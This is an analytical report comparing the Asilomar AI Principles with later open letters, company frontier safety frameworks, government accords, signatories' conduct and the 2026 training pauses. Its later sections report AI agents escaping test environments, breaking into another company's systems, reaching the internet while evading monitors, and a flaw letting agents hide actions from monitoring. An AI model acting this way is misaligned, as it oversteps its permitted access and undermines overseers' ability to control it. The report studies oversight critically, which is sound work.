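| Starting point | Development is acceptable if it meets the conditions | Prohibition until the conditions are met |
| First condition | It serves widely shared ethical ideals | Broad scientific consensus that developers will do it safely and controllably |
| Second condition | It benefits all humanity, not one state or organisation | Strong public buy-in |
| Who judges | Not specified | Scientists and the public |

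The 2025 statement and Principle 23 each set conditions that the other lacks. Suppose that nearly all AI scientists agreed that a company could build superintelligence safely, and 80% of the public approved. The 2025 statement would then allow the project even if the company's owners kept all the gains, which would breach Principle 23. A charity that planned to share every benefit equally might satisfy Principle 23, but the 2025 statement would require it to wait if scientists doubted that it could control the system.

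The conditions in the 2025 statement are easier to test, since researchers can survey scientists and the public, whereas nobody has a method for measuring service to shared ideals. However, the statement does not set a figure for "broad" or "strong", or specify which public should decide. FLI released a poll with the statement, but it covered only Americans, who cannot give consent for "all humanity". Hardin (2026), in *Prominent Scientists, Faith Leaders, Policymakers and Artists Call for a Prohibition*, reports that 64% of respondents thought nobody should develop superintelligence until scientists agree that it is safe and controllable. Max Tegmark claimed in the same release that 95% of Americans did not want a race to superintelligence. That figure appears to include everyone except the 5% who supported the existing, unregulated pace of development, and some of the 95% may have had no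 view on superintelligence.

A prohibition also needs a clear definition of what it prohibits. The statement's preamble describes superintelligence as AI that significantly outperforms all humans on "essentially all" cognitive tasks, while the press release uses "most". A system that significantly outperformed all humans on 60% of these tasks would meet the press release's definition but not the preamble's.

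Stuart Russell, who signed both the principles and the statement, denied that the statement was "a ban or even a moratorium in the usual sense". In his view, it simply requires adequate safety measures for a technology that its own developers think might cause human extinction. This reasonably describes the first condition, because governments already forbid the sale of new drugs until companies show that they work safely. It does not account for the second condition, since drug companies do not have to show that the public wants their products to exist.

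### Pacing the Frontier

On 28 July 2026, AI industry workers published "Pacing the Frontier", a letter about automated AI research, the main subject of Principle 22. "Pacing the Frontier" warned that such research might accelerate progress "beyond our ability to understand or control the resulting systems". It asked the US government to support an international effort to develop technical and governance tools for deliberately controlling the pace of progress. *More than 1,200 AI workers across Anthropic, DeepMind, OpenAI, and Meta* (Nolan, 2026) notes that the signatories did not ask any company to slow down yet. The letter followed an incident in which OpenAI's models escaped a test environment and broke into the systems of another company, Hugging Face.

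Principle 22 puts a duty on people who build self-improving systems. The 2026 letter addresses the pace of the whole field, so it also covers the case in which several companies' discoveries accelerate one another even though none of them designed such a system. The signatories also admit that the world "lacks the technical and governance tools" to pace progress across the frontier. If they are right, nobody had provided some of the most useful control measures in the nine years since the Asilomar conference.

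The letter does not mention the principles. Ignorance cannot fully explain the omission, because Anca Dragan signed both, the principles as a Berkeley researcher and the letter as head of AI safety and alignment at Google DeepMind. Dario Amodei and Jack Clark of Anthropic, Jakub Pachocki of OpenAI and Shengjia Zhao of Meta also signed the letter. OpenAI and Anthropic endorsed it as companies, which FLI's form for individuals did not allow.

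The number of signatures was 1,134 on the first day, of which 267 were anonymous, according to akrolsmir (2026), in *Pacing the Frontier*. Willison later reported 1,324. Unlike the Asilomar total, these figures can be compared with a known population. The blogger Zvi Mowshowitz, writing as thezvi, in *Frontier Lab Employee Open Letter*, reproduces an early estimate of the share of staff who signed:

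| Employer | Share of staff who signed | Signatories | Staff on LinkedIn (rounded) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Anthropic | 9.8% | 546 | 5,600 |
| OpenAI | 3.3% | 350 | 10,500 |
| Google DeepMind | 1.9% | 199 | 10,200 |

The staff totals include people in sales, law and other departments, so the share among researchers may be higher.

The signatories disagreed about what should come next. One OpenAI employee thought the world might soon need an internationally coordinated slowdown or an indefinite ban, while a colleague wrote that he was "not in favor of stopping". Mowshowitz thought it was right to keep the letter vague, because people could then support preparation without accepting any particular view of the danger. The 90% rule at Asilomar also favoured wording that people with different views could accept.

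Nate Soares, who had wanted a stronger Principle 21 in 2017, made a similar complaint about this letter. He argued that if engineers disagreed over whether a bridge's chance of collapsing was 2–20% or above 90%, the authorities would close it at once. The comparison is fair as a criticism of the letter's mild tone. But no government can stop AI development everywhere the way one authority can order a bridge closed, so governments that agreed with Soares would still need the tools that the signatories asked for.

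### Who signed which letter

*What open letters have been written about AI safety?* notes that texts with different ideas drew different signatories. The heads of AI companies have mostly signed the texts that asked least of them in the short term. Demis Hassabis signed the Asilomar Principles. In May 2023 he, Sam Altman and Dario Amodei signed a one-sentence statement from the Center for AI Safety that reducing the risk of extinction from AI should be "a global priority". None of the three had signed the pause letter two months earlier. Amodei signed "Pacing the Frontier", which asked governments for tools but asked nothing immediate of companies. This pattern may reflect self-interest, but a company head could also sincerely believe that pausing alone would let a less careful rival take the lead.

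Outside the companies, the coalition has broadened. Yoshua Bengio, Russell and the actor Joseph Gordon-Levitt signed both the Asilomar Principles and the 2025 statement. New signatories in 2025 included Geoffrey Hinton, the conservative commentators Steve Bannon and Glenn Beck, the former US national security adviser Susan Rice, Prince Harry, and several religious leaders. The Center for AI Safety's *AI Safety Newsletter 65* calls the 2025 signatories the broadest group ever to sign an open letter on AI safety. The newsletter reported over 50,000 signatures, and FLI's list of letters now shows 134,015.

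Open letters also covered a wider range of subjects in 2026. Individuals and organisations endorsed *The Pro-Human AI Declaration* (2026), including the American Federation of Teachers, the actors' union SAG-AFTRA, the Congress of Christian Leaders and FLI itself. In July more than 200 economists and AI researchers signed "We Must Act Now", a four-sentence statement from Stanford's Digital Economy Lab. Görgen (2026) reports in *The World Must Decide How to Govern AI* that the signatories predict an economic transformation "larger than the Industrial Revolution" and ask governments and industry to steer AI towards complementing workers. Erik Brynjolfsson, who served on the Asilomar organising committee, directs the lab. The statement is closest to Principle 15, on shared prosperity, and Principle 20, on planning for profound change.

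At the United Nations that September, world leaders called for slower and better coordinated AI development. In *Statement*, Aguirre (2026) welcomed the call on FLI's behalf but wanted practical solutions. In November, after Meta's chief warned that superintelligence was arriving, Common Dreams' *Urgent Calls to Halt AI Race Grow* (2026) quoted a congresswoman who asked how many more engineers and scientists had to speak out before Congress regulated the industry.

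## AI companies' written safety policies compared with the principles

By 2026 the companies closest to building self-improving AI had written their own rules on the subjects of Principles 21 to 23. The oldest of these documents, OpenAI's Charter, is a short statement of aims published in April 2018, 15 months after the Asilomar conference.

### OpenAI's Charter and Principle 23

In the Charter, OpenAI promised to use any influence it gained over the deployment of AGI "for the benefit of all", and to avoid enabling uses that "unduly concentrate power". The closest match in the Asilomar list is Principle 23:

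| Element | Principle 23 | OpenAI's Charter |
|---|---|---|
| Technology | Superintelligence | AGI, meaning highly autonomous systems that outperform humans at most economically valuable work |
| Activity | Development | Deployment and use |
| Values | "widely shared ethical ideals" | A "primary fiduciary duty" to humanity |
| Beneficiaries | "all humanity" | "all" |
| Power | Not for "one state or organization" | No uses that "unduly" concentrate it |

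OpenAI's Charter covers less powerful systems than Principle 23 does, but its promise about benefits sets no condition on building them. Its pledge to avoid uses of AI that "unduly concentrate power" also permits some concentration, and OpenAI would decide how much was too much.

In its Charter, OpenAI promises to stop competing with and start helping any "value-aligned, safety-conscious project" that comes close to building AGI first. A typical trigger would be a better-than-even chance that the project would succeed within two years. This promise goes well beyond the cooperation described in Principle 5, because a company that kept it would give up its main product.

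OpenAI would also judge for itself whether the conditions held. If it gave a rival a 60% chance of building AGI within two years and itself 65%, it could conclude that the rival was not ahead. If it gave the rival 70%, it could still decide that the rival was not careful enough to deserve help. Companies tend to consider themselves more responsible than their competitors, so the clause might never apply.

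The clause's current status is unclear. Not For Private Gain, a group that campaigned over OpenAI's restructuring, judged in November 2025 that the clause had survived along with the rest of the Charter. In April 2026 OpenAI published five new principles: democratization, empowerment, universal prosperity, resilience and adaptability. BeInCrypto's *OpenAI Warns Superintelligence Could Concentrate Power Without Decentralization* describes them as replacing the Charter, but the Charter was still on OpenAI's website in June. According to Index.vn, the new text does not mention stepping aside for a rival.

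OpenAI has kept the language about benefits. In 2026 it wrote that it did not want power "concentrated among a few companies, governments, or individuals". This wording is closer to the last phrase of Principle 23 than the Charter's wording is.

The Charter does not mention the Asilomar Principles, and some of its wording predates them. OpenAI's launch announcement in December 2015 gave its goal as advancing AI in the way "most likely to benefit humanity as a whole". Fortune (2026) found the same goal in OpenAI's filings for 2016 and 2017, along with a wish to distribute AI's benefits "as widely and evenly" as possible. The clauses on power and rivals could have drawn on Asilomar, which Altman and Amodei both attended, or equally on Bostrom's *Superintelligence*, which discusses both subjects at length.

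### Three sets of AI R&D thresholds

The companies' rules closest to Principle 22 are the AI R&D thresholds in their frontier safety frameworks. Each threshold is a level of ability at automating AI research that triggers extra safeguards. The table gives the thresholds from Anthropic's last policy before its 2026 rewrite, OpenAI's April 2025 framework and Google DeepMind's September 2025 framework.

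| Company | Lower threshold | Upper threshold | Response |
|---|---|---|---|
| Anthropic, version 2.2 | Fully automates the work of an entry-level researcher who works remotely | Fits about two years of average 2018–2024 progress into one year | Stronger security at each level, and at the lower one a written case about models that pursue goals of their own |
| OpenAI, version 2 | Helps as much as giving every researcher an excellent mid-career engineer as an assistant, compared with 2024 | Is a superhuman research scientist, or produces a new generation of models in a fifth of the 2024 time for several months | Stronger security at the lower level; at the upper one, a halt to development until OpenAI has specified adequate safeguards |
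| Google DeepMind, version 3.0 | Has made AI progress substantially faster than in the past | Fully automates the work of any Google team that improves AI, at similar cost | Stronger security at each level, and a safety review before deployment |

These thresholds are much more exact than the principles' phrase "rapidly increasing quality". Anthropic's upper threshold, two years of progress in one, meant roughly 1,000-fold growth in effective computing power in a year, because the company estimated that this measure, which combines more hardware with better algorithms, had grown about 35-fold a year.

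Anthropic's upper threshold was double the normal pace, while OpenAI's threshold for speed is five times the pace of 2024. The baselines differ somewhat, but a laboratory that tripled its speed would probably have crossed Anthropic's threshold and not OpenAI's.

OpenAI's measure of speed also detects the change late. Its example of a fivefold acceleration is a new generation of models every four weeks instead of about every 20 weeks. If OpenAI waited three months to confirm that the pace was sustained, it would have three new generations, equal to more than a year of progress at the 2024 rate. The other test, a superhuman research scientist, should give earlier warning. But *OpenAI’s red line for AI self-improvement is fundamentally flawed* objects that OpenAI does not explain how such a system would differ from today's models, which already exceed people at some narrow tasks.

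### What Principle 22 covers and the frameworks leave out

The companies' frameworks are stricter than Principle 22 in one respect, because they test what a model can do regardless of what it was built for. Their thresholds would apply to a general coding assistant that turned out to be able to run AI research. Principle 22 might exempt that assistant because it covers only systems "designed" to recursively self-improve or self-replicate.

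The policies are weaker on self-replication, which Google DeepMind, Anthropic and OpenAI all once treated as a main danger. The first version of DeepMind's framework listed "Autonomy" as a separate domain, according to AGORA's *Google DeepMind Frontier Safety Framework Version 1.0*, and a model reached the threshold if it could acquire resources and use them to run more copies of itself. Version 3.1 of Google DeepMind's *Frontier Safety Framework*, from April 2026, has no such domain. In October 2024, Anthropic replaced its threshold for autonomous replication with a "checkpoint", a level of ability that prompts further testing. In April 2025, OpenAI moved replication to a list of research subjects that do not trigger fixed safeguards. The companies may have reasoned that a model able to survive on its own would first show skill at AI research or hacking. But the prototype virus from the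 University of Toronto could spread without being able to advance AI research.

A company also decides for itself whether its model has crossed a threshold. *OpenAI's red line for AI self-improvement* notes that outside groups tested GPT-5.5 for biological and cyber dangers, while self-improvement was the only tracked category with no external evaluator. Government institutes already have knowledge of biology and hacking, but testing a model's ability to do AI research may require access to a company's unreleased methods. This explains the lack of external evaluation but also makes it more serious, because outsiders know least about the work that could accelerate fastest.

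A policy can also be vague about what the company must do once a model crosses a threshold. *OpenAI rewrote its Preparedness Framework* notes that OpenAI had not yet worked out what safeguards a "Critical" model would need. An order to halt until someone specifies those safeguards is stricter than anything in Principle 22, but the company can end the halt by writing the specification.

### What Anthropic changed about pausing

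Anthropic published the first Responsible Scaling Policy in September 2023. As GovAI's *Anthropic’s RSP v3.0* explains, the company committed to pause development and deployment if it could not put adequate protections in place before its models reached the next capability level. The commitment did not depend on what other companies did.

Version 3.0 of Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2026), which took effect on 24 February 2026, ended that promise. It begins with recommendations for the whole industry and includes an appendix on commitments that depend on competitors. Semafor's *Anthropic eases AI safety restrictions to avoid slowing development* (2026) reported that Anthropic would no longer pause if it lacked a significant lead over a competitor. Anthropic argued that if a careful developer stopped while others continued, the least careful would set the pace and the careful one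 could no longer do safety research on the best models.

This argument has some force, because a pause by one of three equally advanced companies might delay the danger by only a few weeks and would leave that company with less influence. But if each of the three will stop only when the other two do, none of them will stop first. Keeping the original promise would also have put Anthropic at a disadvantage, which gave rivals and governments a reason to believe its warnings. Anthropic itself decides whether it has a significant lead, so it could sincerely believe that it was never far enough ahead.

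In exchange, Version 3.0 requires Anthropic to publish a Frontier Safety Roadmap, which sets out its safety plans, and Risk Reports, which assess the dangers from its models, with a procedure for external review. The reports include some risk estimates, which Principle 21 does not require, so readers can compare the company's assessment with its precautions, although Anthropic may redact parts.

Anthropic has also revised the policy more often since version 3.0. It issued four versions in the 29 months before that. It lists three updates in April and May 2026, and version 3.4 followed on 8 July. Frequent updates can let Anthropic correct mistakes quickly. In version 3.3, for example, it revised a threshold for chemical and biological weapons. But people who rely on a promise in the policy cannot assume that it will last even two months. Anthropic kept the appendix on competitors in version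 3.4.

OpenAI had made a similar change earlier. Its 2023 framework ruled out releasing a model that posed more than a "medium" risk. Under the 2025 version, according to Fortune (2025), OpenAI would consider releasing a "critical" risk model if a rival had already released something similar. It would have to announce the change publicly and keep its safeguards stronger than the rival's, though this would be a low standard if the rival's safeguards were weak.

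The Center for AI Safety led a public statement against Anthropic in November 2026. More than 1,000 people signed it, according to the center's newsletter *AISN #86*, accusing the company of racing towards superintelligence while weakening its commitments. The newsletter also says that Anthropic, by concentrating on AI coding, has advanced recursive self-improvement more aggressively than any other company. It gives no measurement to support that comparison, and OpenAI has an explicit target date for an automated AI researcher.

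### Later revisions at OpenAI and Google DeepMind

DeepMind published version 3.1 of its Frontier Safety Framework on 17 April 2026. It added "tracked capability levels", which Google DeepMind (2025) introduced alongside its existing critical ones. One of them covers a model's ability to avoid detection (stealth) and to recognise its own circumstances (situational awareness). The company also merged its rules on AI research with those on misalignment, the danger that a model pursues aims its developers did not intend. This makes sense because a misaligned model that does AI research could pass its faults on to its successor. *Google DeepMind’s Frontier Safety Framework v3.1* calls the update an improvement overall, but says the new governance section is thin and the framework still depends on the company's own judgement.

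OpenAI was rewriting its framework by August 2026, according to *OpenAI is rewriting its safety rules after the Hugging Face breach* (Constantin, 2026). The April 2025 text appears to be the latest complete version, but OpenAI has since described stricter procedures. In September, OpenAI's *Towards safety cases for frontier AI training* argued that companies should have to produce structured safety documents before they continue any frontier run of reinforcement learning, a form of training by trial and error. Ideally these would be "safety cases", the evidence-based arguments that engineers use in aviation and nuclear power. OpenAI admits it cannot yet make them as rigorous for AI.

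By November the company required a safety review before a model could move from research to internal use, and another before public release. OpenAI's *Managing frontier AI risk* (2026) adds that the company considers it responsible to train frontier models without live internet access and has its strongest models look for ways out of the test environment. These are the kind of "strict safety and control measures" that Principle 22 calls for but does not describe. They also apply during training, when a self-improving system would first become dangerous.

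InfoCom's *Η OpenAI προτείνει όρια και δικλίδες ασφαλείας για την υπερνοημοσύνη* (2026) reports that OpenAI's leaders, Altman and company president Greg Brockman, then proposed shared limits on how far superintelligence may exceed human abilities. They argue that people could lose control of even a perfectly aligned system if they could no longer understand what it did. Companies could raise the limits as safety techniques improved, but would have to demonstrate adequate safeguards before crossing each one. The proposal is compatible with Principle 19, which does not forbid people to impose limits on AI.

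Progress toward the limits is difficult to measure. OpenAI suggests relying partly on perplexity, which measures how well a model predicts text. A model that typically gives the correct next word a probability of one in four has a perplexity of 4, and lower scores are better. InfoCom reports that OpenAI's chief scientist, Jakub Pachocki, acknowledges that different laboratories' scores are hard to compare and that perplexity misses gains from step-by-step reasoning. A model could therefore become much better at AI research without approaching the limit. The proposal also leaves open who would enforce the limits, although OpenAI thinks society should decide how far superintelligence may go.

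### FLI's grades and Principle 21

FLI now grades AI companies twice a year. The grades for "existential safety" in Future of Life Institute's *AI Safety Index* (2026) are the nearest thing to a test of Principle 21:

| Company | Existential safety | Overall |
|---|---|---|
| Anthropic | D+ | C+ |
| OpenAI | D+ | C |
| Google DeepMind | D | C |
| Meta | F | D+ |
| Z.ai | F | D- |
| Alibaba Cloud | F | D- |
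| xAI | F | F |
| DeepSeek | F | F |
| Mistral | F | F |

FLI staff collected evidence up to 3 June 2026 on 37 indicators. Four of these concern existential safety: the company's strategy, its monitoring and control of models in internal use, its own safety research and its support for outside researchers. FLI also surveyed all nine companies, and five replied. Seven experts then graded the companies in the areas they knew best, weighting the indicators as they saw fit, and FLI averaged their grades. The reviewers found that even the top three companies had "no explicit safety strategy" and scored higher mainly because of their research record and support for outside researchers. One reviewer called Anthropic's plan to reduce the danger "sensible but entirely inadequate".

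FLI acknowledges that company secrecy limits the evidence. A company that does not disclose its good precautions would look like one with none. FLI also keeps individual reviewers' grades confidential, so a D could mean that every reviewer gave a D or that half gave a C and half an F. The Independent reported that no company scored above a D for existential risk in the previous edition. A rise to D+ is too small to show progress, particularly since a new reviewer had joined the panel.

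FLI also has a stake in the subject. It published the principles, and one of its 37 indicators is whether a company endorsed its 2025 statement on superintelligence. Stuart Russell, one of the seven reviewers, sat on the Asilomar organising committee. The panel includes people from outside FLI's circle, and the statement affects only the information-sharing grade, so this conflict of interest cannot explain the low marks for existential safety. But a panel that thought the danger remote would probably have given higher marks.

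None of the indicators measures whether a company follows the Asilomar Principles. The index also grades companies against absolute standards, so a company that sincerely estimated the risk at one in a million could get an F and still comply with Principle 21. Anthropic could not easily use this defence, because Amodei's estimate of the risk is far higher.

### Promises made to governments

At a summit in Seoul in May 2024, 16 companies agreed to the Frontier AI Safety Commitments, which the British and South Korean governments had arranged. They promised to publish safety frameworks before the next summit, in Paris in February 2025, and to set thresholds beyond which a severe risk would be intolerable. They also promised not to develop or deploy a model if they could not keep its risks below those thresholds.

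The Seoul promise is stronger than Principles 21 and 22 because it names the companies, sets a deadline and specifies what they must do if precautions fail. It makes no exception for a company whose rivals continue development. The later retreat from pausing is therefore hard to reconcile with the promise, although companies choose their own thresholds and could comply by raising them. FLI found in 2026 that signatories Mistral and Zhipu AI (now Z.ai) had not met even the simplest requirement, which was to publish a framework.

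The White House Accord on Super Intelligence, signed on 29 September 2026 by Trump and the leaders of Anthropic, Google, Meta, Nvidia, OpenAI and xAI, is weaker on the subjects that the long-term principles cover. Each company agreed to monitor its models, give an internal team the power to check that monitoring, hire an independent auditor and put a committee of independent directors in charge of oversight. The Western Journal's *White House Releases 4-Point AI Accord Signed by Trump and Industry Leaders* quotes a promise that models will "not hack or access technical systems in unintended ways".

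Despite its title, the accord says little about superintelligence. Center for AI Safety's *AISN #83* says that "super intelligence" is Trump's preferred name for AI in general. The accord's main provisions cover cybersecurity, biological and chemical threats, and unauthorised access. They set no threshold for self-improvement and do not specify who must benefit. Business Standard's *US AI accord* notes that the accord is voluntary and that the companies did not agree on a common auditor or a single testing method. The audit of earlier White House commitments suggests that such promises work poorly where outsiders cannot see whether companies comply.

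The accord could still affect how fast companies race, because they also agreed to meet regularly to set safety standards. Antitrust law discourages competitors from agreeing to slow down, and a lawsuit already accuses four of them of making such an agreement. The Center for AI Safety thinks government approval of these meetings could work as an antitrust waiver. If it did, the accord would give companies a practical way to follow Principle 5, although a court might not accept a voluntary document as permission.

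### Where the policies came from

The companies do not present their frameworks as applications of the Asilomar Principles. Their most direct source is the testing group METR, whose *Common Elements of Frontier AI Safety Policies* states that METR introduced the idea in 2023 and that the first company adopted such a policy that September. METR's claim about its own importance needs some caution, as FLI's does, but it is consistent with the publication dates. Anthropic published its policy in September 2023, OpenAI in December and DeepMind in May 2024, all more than six years after the Asilomar conference.

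Progress in the companies' own laboratories is another likely cause. OpenAI says it created its framework to track growing capabilities and plan its response. The cause of its 2026 changes is even clearer, since OpenAI's *Pacing model development in an era of cyber-critical capabilities* (2026) attributes their urgency to the Hugging Face incident and to signs that the Astra model might be critically dangerous in cybersecurity.

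Governments also asked for such policies. Before its AI summit in November 2023, Britain asked leading companies to publish their safety practices, including how they would respond to growing capabilities. DeepMind released its first framework four days before the Seoul summit opened. According to GovAI, the companies' frameworks then became a foundation for California's SB 53, New York's RAISE Act and the EU's AI Act.

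The best evidence linking the frameworks to Asilomar is that some of the same people were involved in both. Anca Dragan signed the principles in 2017 and co-wrote DeepMind's announcement of its first framework with Helen King and Allan Dafoe. Dafoe had written with Bostrom about who should benefit from superintelligence. Amodei, who leads Anthropic, had discussed the dangers of AGI at the workshop. They may have carried ideas from Asilomar into company policy, but they had also read the same books and worked on the same problems before and after the conference. The frameworks' central method, a capability test that triggers a specified safeguard, does not appear in the 23 principles.

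## What prominent signatories have done since 2017

Individuals, not companies, signed the Asilomar Principles. Some signatories now run AI companies, and others campaign to restrain those companies. Their conduct is another place to look for effects of the long-term principles.

### Conduct the principles would lead one to expect

| Principle | Conduct that would fit | Conduct that would count against it |
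|---|---|---|
| 19, Capability Caution | Planning for several possible levels of AI | Relying on the firm belief that AI will stop at some level |
| 20, Importance | Giving advanced AI care and money to match the change the person expects | Predicting a profound change and preparing for a small one |
| 21, Risks | Safety work in proportion to the person's own estimate of the danger | Citing a high risk of catastrophe and doing little to reduce it |
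| 22, Recursive Self-Improvement | Having controls in place before automating AI research, and stopping if they fail | Carrying on with controls the person knows to be inadequate |
| 23, Common Good | Arranging in advance to share the benefits and limit one's own power | Keeping the gains or the control for one company or state |

None of the principles forbids building advanced AI, so running an AI company does not in itself breach them. Elon Musk also has a far greater obligation under Principle 21 than Yann LeCun, because Musk thinks the danger is substantial and LeCun thinks it is tiny.

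When California endorsed the principles in 2018, the Future of Life Institute named signatories including Musk, Demis Hassabis, Yoshua Bengio, Stuart Russell, Jeff Dean of Google, and Tasha McCauley, who sat on OpenAI's board until 2023. LeCun also agreed to the principles, according to *What open letters have been written about AI safety?* Some lists of signatories include Ilya Sutskever, a co-founder of OpenAI, and Dario Amodei, but the institute's announcement names neither, so the conduct of these two is weaker evidence about the effect of signing. All of these people are famous, so they are a poor guide to the other 5,700 signatories.

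### Hassabis

Hassabis, who co-founded DeepMind in 2010, has continued to build frontier systems at Google since 2017. He did not sign the pause letter, but he signed the 22-word extinction statement in May 2023. Fortune (2023) wrote that the statement attracted leading figures like him partly because it left out the contentious call for a pause.

His position had changed by July 2026. In an essay that month, he warned that capabilities were advancing faster than researchers' understanding of them, and that increasingly independent, recursively self-improving systems were in prospect. He proposed an industry-wide standards body that would test frontier models before release and could eventually coordinate a slowdown if the risks became severe, according to Business Standard's *From AI race to AI brakes*.

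Hassabis's proposal fits Principles 21 and 22 fairly well, since the body would provide the outside check that Principle 22 lacks. But testing before release would miss a self-improving system that a company used only internally. Hassabis also made the slowdown depend on a body that did not yet exist, so the proposal placed no immediate limit on his own company.

### Musk

Musk helped found OpenAI and left it in 2018. In March 2023 he signed the pause letter, and in the same year he started xAI, a competitor to OpenAI. This did not literally break the letter's terms, because a new company could not yet train anything more powerful than GPT-4, but it added another company to the race that the letter called out of control.

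In a July 2026 interview with The Economist, Musk proposed that AI companies give one another early access to their models to check for security risks before release. Rivals have the skill and motive to find faults. However, they also have a motive to exaggerate them, since a delay would help them, and a company might hesitate to show its best model to the people most able to copy it.

Musk did not sign the 2025 call for a prohibition on superintelligence, as Futurism's *Steves Unite* pointed out. He sees at least a one-in-ten chance of catastrophe, and Principle 21 calls for mitigation efforts in proportion to the expected harm. His company's record is hard to reconcile with that standard. xAI raised $20 billion to speed up its infrastructure and AI development, according to Outlook India's *Why AI's Frontier Leaders Are Warning About The Race They Started*, and it received an F for existential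 safety in the 2026 AI Safety Index.

### Sutskever

In July 2023, Sutskever became co-leader of an OpenAI team working on controlling superintelligence. That November he, McCauley and two other directors voted to remove Sam Altman as chief executive. The board said it removed him because he had not been consistently candid with it, so the vote is poor evidence of a dispute about safety. Sutskever said within days that he regretted his part in the vote, and Altman returned.

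Ilya Sutskever left OpenAI in May 2024 and the next month co-founded Safe Superintelligence, a company whose only planned product was a safe superintelligence. A company with nothing to sell in the meantime is under less pressure to rush a release. Its plan is consistent with Principle 22 if its controls are good, but outsiders get no weaker versions to test and would have to take the company's word about those controls until late in the process.

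### LeCun

LeCun has never accepted that extinction is a serious risk. No leader from Meta, where he was chief AI scientist, had signed the 2023 extinction statement when it came out, according to the Center for AI Safety's *AI Extinction Statement Press Release*. He replied publicly that people could not usefully discuss how to make superhuman AI safe until someone had a basic design for it. He has since left Meta to pursue his alternative to language models.

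He also championed Meta's practice of releasing the weights of its Llama models, so that anyone could run and modify them. This bears on Principle 23 because it spreads AI beyond one company. But it is hard to reconcile with Principle 22, because nobody can impose strict controls on a model after thousands of strangers have copied it. In 2023, LeCun could have correctly answered that Llama was nowhere near able to improve itself.

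His conduct is consistent with Principle 21, given his own low estimate of the danger.

### Bengio and Russell

Bengio changed course more than any of the others. In 2017 he had commented on shared prosperity, not on any of the long-term principles. In 2023 he signed both the pause letter and the extinction statement, and described several ways AI could become dangerous. He thought a system might adopt subgoals that achieved what a person had asked for at too great a cost, or that systems might eventually face a kind of evolutionary pressure to protect themselves. DW's *Top AI executives warn of 'risk of extinction'* reports that he called for more research on safety and policy, and for a rule forbidding AI systems to pursue goals in the real world. In June 2025 he launched LawZero, a non-profit that aims to design AI that can predict and explain without having goals of its own.

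Russell had argued for years that engineers should build machines that are uncertain about what people want. In July 2023 he, Bengio and Amodei testified at the same Senate hearing. Russell asked for a mandatory kill switch that would shut down any system that broke into other computers or copied itself. His proposal resembles the self-replication clause in Principle 22, but it specifies which behavior would trigger a response and what that response would be. He and Bengio also signed the 2025 call for a prohibition.

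Both men's actions closely fit Principles 21 and 22. Neither runs a company that would lose customers by slowing down, so they could act on their beliefs at less commercial cost than Hassabis or Musk. They have also had less direct control over the systems they worry about.

### OpenAI's structure and Musk's lawsuit

The most thorough public dispute about a promise like Principle 23 took place in a court in Oakland, California. OpenAI began in 2015 as a non-profit research laboratory and in 2019 created a for-profit subsidiary under the non-profit's control. In 2025 it converted the subsidiary into a public benefit corporation, a company whose directors may weigh a stated public purpose alongside profit.

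Musk, who had given OpenAI $38 million in its early years, sued the company, Altman and its president, Greg Brockman, in 2024. He argued that they had broken a promise to keep OpenAI a non-profit and had enriched themselves from charitable donations. He asked the court to remove Altman and Brockman from their posts, unwind the restructuring and order a payment that news reports put at $130 billion to $150 billion. According to Gold and Delouya (2026), in *Musk loses case against OpenAI*, the money was to go to OpenAI's non-profit arm, not to Musk.

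OpenAI's lawyers replied that Musk's donations had not committed the company to remaining a non-profit, that a non-profit board still ran it and that its mission had not changed. They said it had needed the new structure to fund its competition with Google DeepMind. They said Musk himself had pushed for a for-profit company, tried to gain control of it and left when he failed. They also said he sued only after he had a competing company to promote.

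Two law professors, Daniel Hemel and John Coates, testified that they saw nothing wrong with OpenAI's for-profit arrangement. CBS News' *Jury unanimously dismisses Elon Musk's lawsuit against OpenAI* reports testimony that the arrangement had generated about $200 billion in value for the non-profit, a little under a quarter of the company's $852 billion valuation.

On 18 May 2026, after a three-week trial, the jury took less than two hours to find that Musk had sued too late. He had three years to claim a breach of charitable trust and two to claim unjust enrichment, according to The Free Press Journal's *'The Judge & Jury Never Actually Ruled On The Merits'*. Musk said he had understood the full extent of the change only in 2023, but the jury found that he had known of the conduct as early as 2021. The jury's finding was advisory, but the judge accepted it and dismissed the case.

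Musk called the decision a "calendar technicality" and announced an appeal. The Decoder's *Elon Musk appeals $134 billion OpenAI loss, calls verdict a "calendar technicality"* (2026) reports that, according to the verdict form, jurors answered only questions about time limits. The verdict left OpenAI's structure in place, but Musk is right that the court did not rule on his main complaint, that OpenAI had not honoured its original mission.

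A win for Musk would not have settled the question under Principle 23 either, because the principle concerns who benefits and does not require a particular legal form. A profitable company might comply if it shared its gains widely, and a non-profit would breach the principle if its directors used superintelligence to dominate everyone else. At Asilomar, Musk warned that a small group with sole control of advanced AI could become dictators. If OpenAI's account is accurate, however, he was himself seeking control of one of the leading developers by 2018.

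### The pauses of 2026

In 2026, OpenAI and Anthropic were both working towards automated AI research, and OpenAI had set a target date for it. That summer, both disclosed that their agents had broken into outside organisations' systems during security tests, and pauses and a cancelled launch followed.

| Date of announcement or report | Company | What stopped | How it ended |
|---|---|---|---|
| 18 August | OpenAI | Training its latest models for deployment | After about two weeks, before the limited release of GPT-6 Astra |
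| 18 August | OpenAI | Its largest planned training run | OpenAI started it on 28 August |
| 31 August | Anthropic | Higher-risk training environments, and outside cyber evaluations | The pause in those environments lasted several weeks |
| 25 September | OpenAI | Training its most capable models | OpenAI resumed on 1 October, after 11 days |
| 28 September | OpenAI | The public release of GPT-6.1 Astra, planned for October | OpenAI shelved the release |

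*OpenAI Is Slowing Down Its AI Training* (Heath, 2026) reported that OpenAI moved resources to safety during the August pause. The hold on the largest run ended on 28 August, according to OpenAI's *Path to Astra* (September 2026), though some articles still described the run as on hold in mid-September. Anthropic announced its narrower pause in *Improving our alignment and security efforts* (August 2026). Reuters' *OpenAI shelves new AI model after internal safety tests, WSJ reports* (September 2026) said that OpenAI shelved GPT-6.1 Astra after the model did not reliably stay within testers' limits in internal tests.

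The September pause is the clearest case of a company acting in line with Principle 22. After a research model used a configuration error to gain limited internet access, OpenAI stopped training, then had teams of AI agents try to break out of its restricted environments. The agents found previously unknown software flaws that let them escape, move between systems and reach the live internet. OpenAI fixed the flaws and reported that it had found no route to the internet that agents could "trivially exploit" while hiding from its monitors (The Tribune's *OpenAI resumes frontier AI model training after 11-day pause over security concerns*).

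"Trivially" doesn't rule out routes that are difficult to exploit, and more capable models will find those routes easier. On 22 October, three weeks after training resumed, the testing groups METR and Redwood Research disclosed flaws they had found in a pilot review earlier in the year. One flaw would have let agents hide hundreds of their actions from monitoring. The Straits Times' *OpenAI resumes frontier AI training after security overhaul* (2026) reports that OpenAI told the two groups it had patched everything affecting its production safeguards, but that they had not verified the fixes. OpenAI itself decided when its controls were strict enough to continue.

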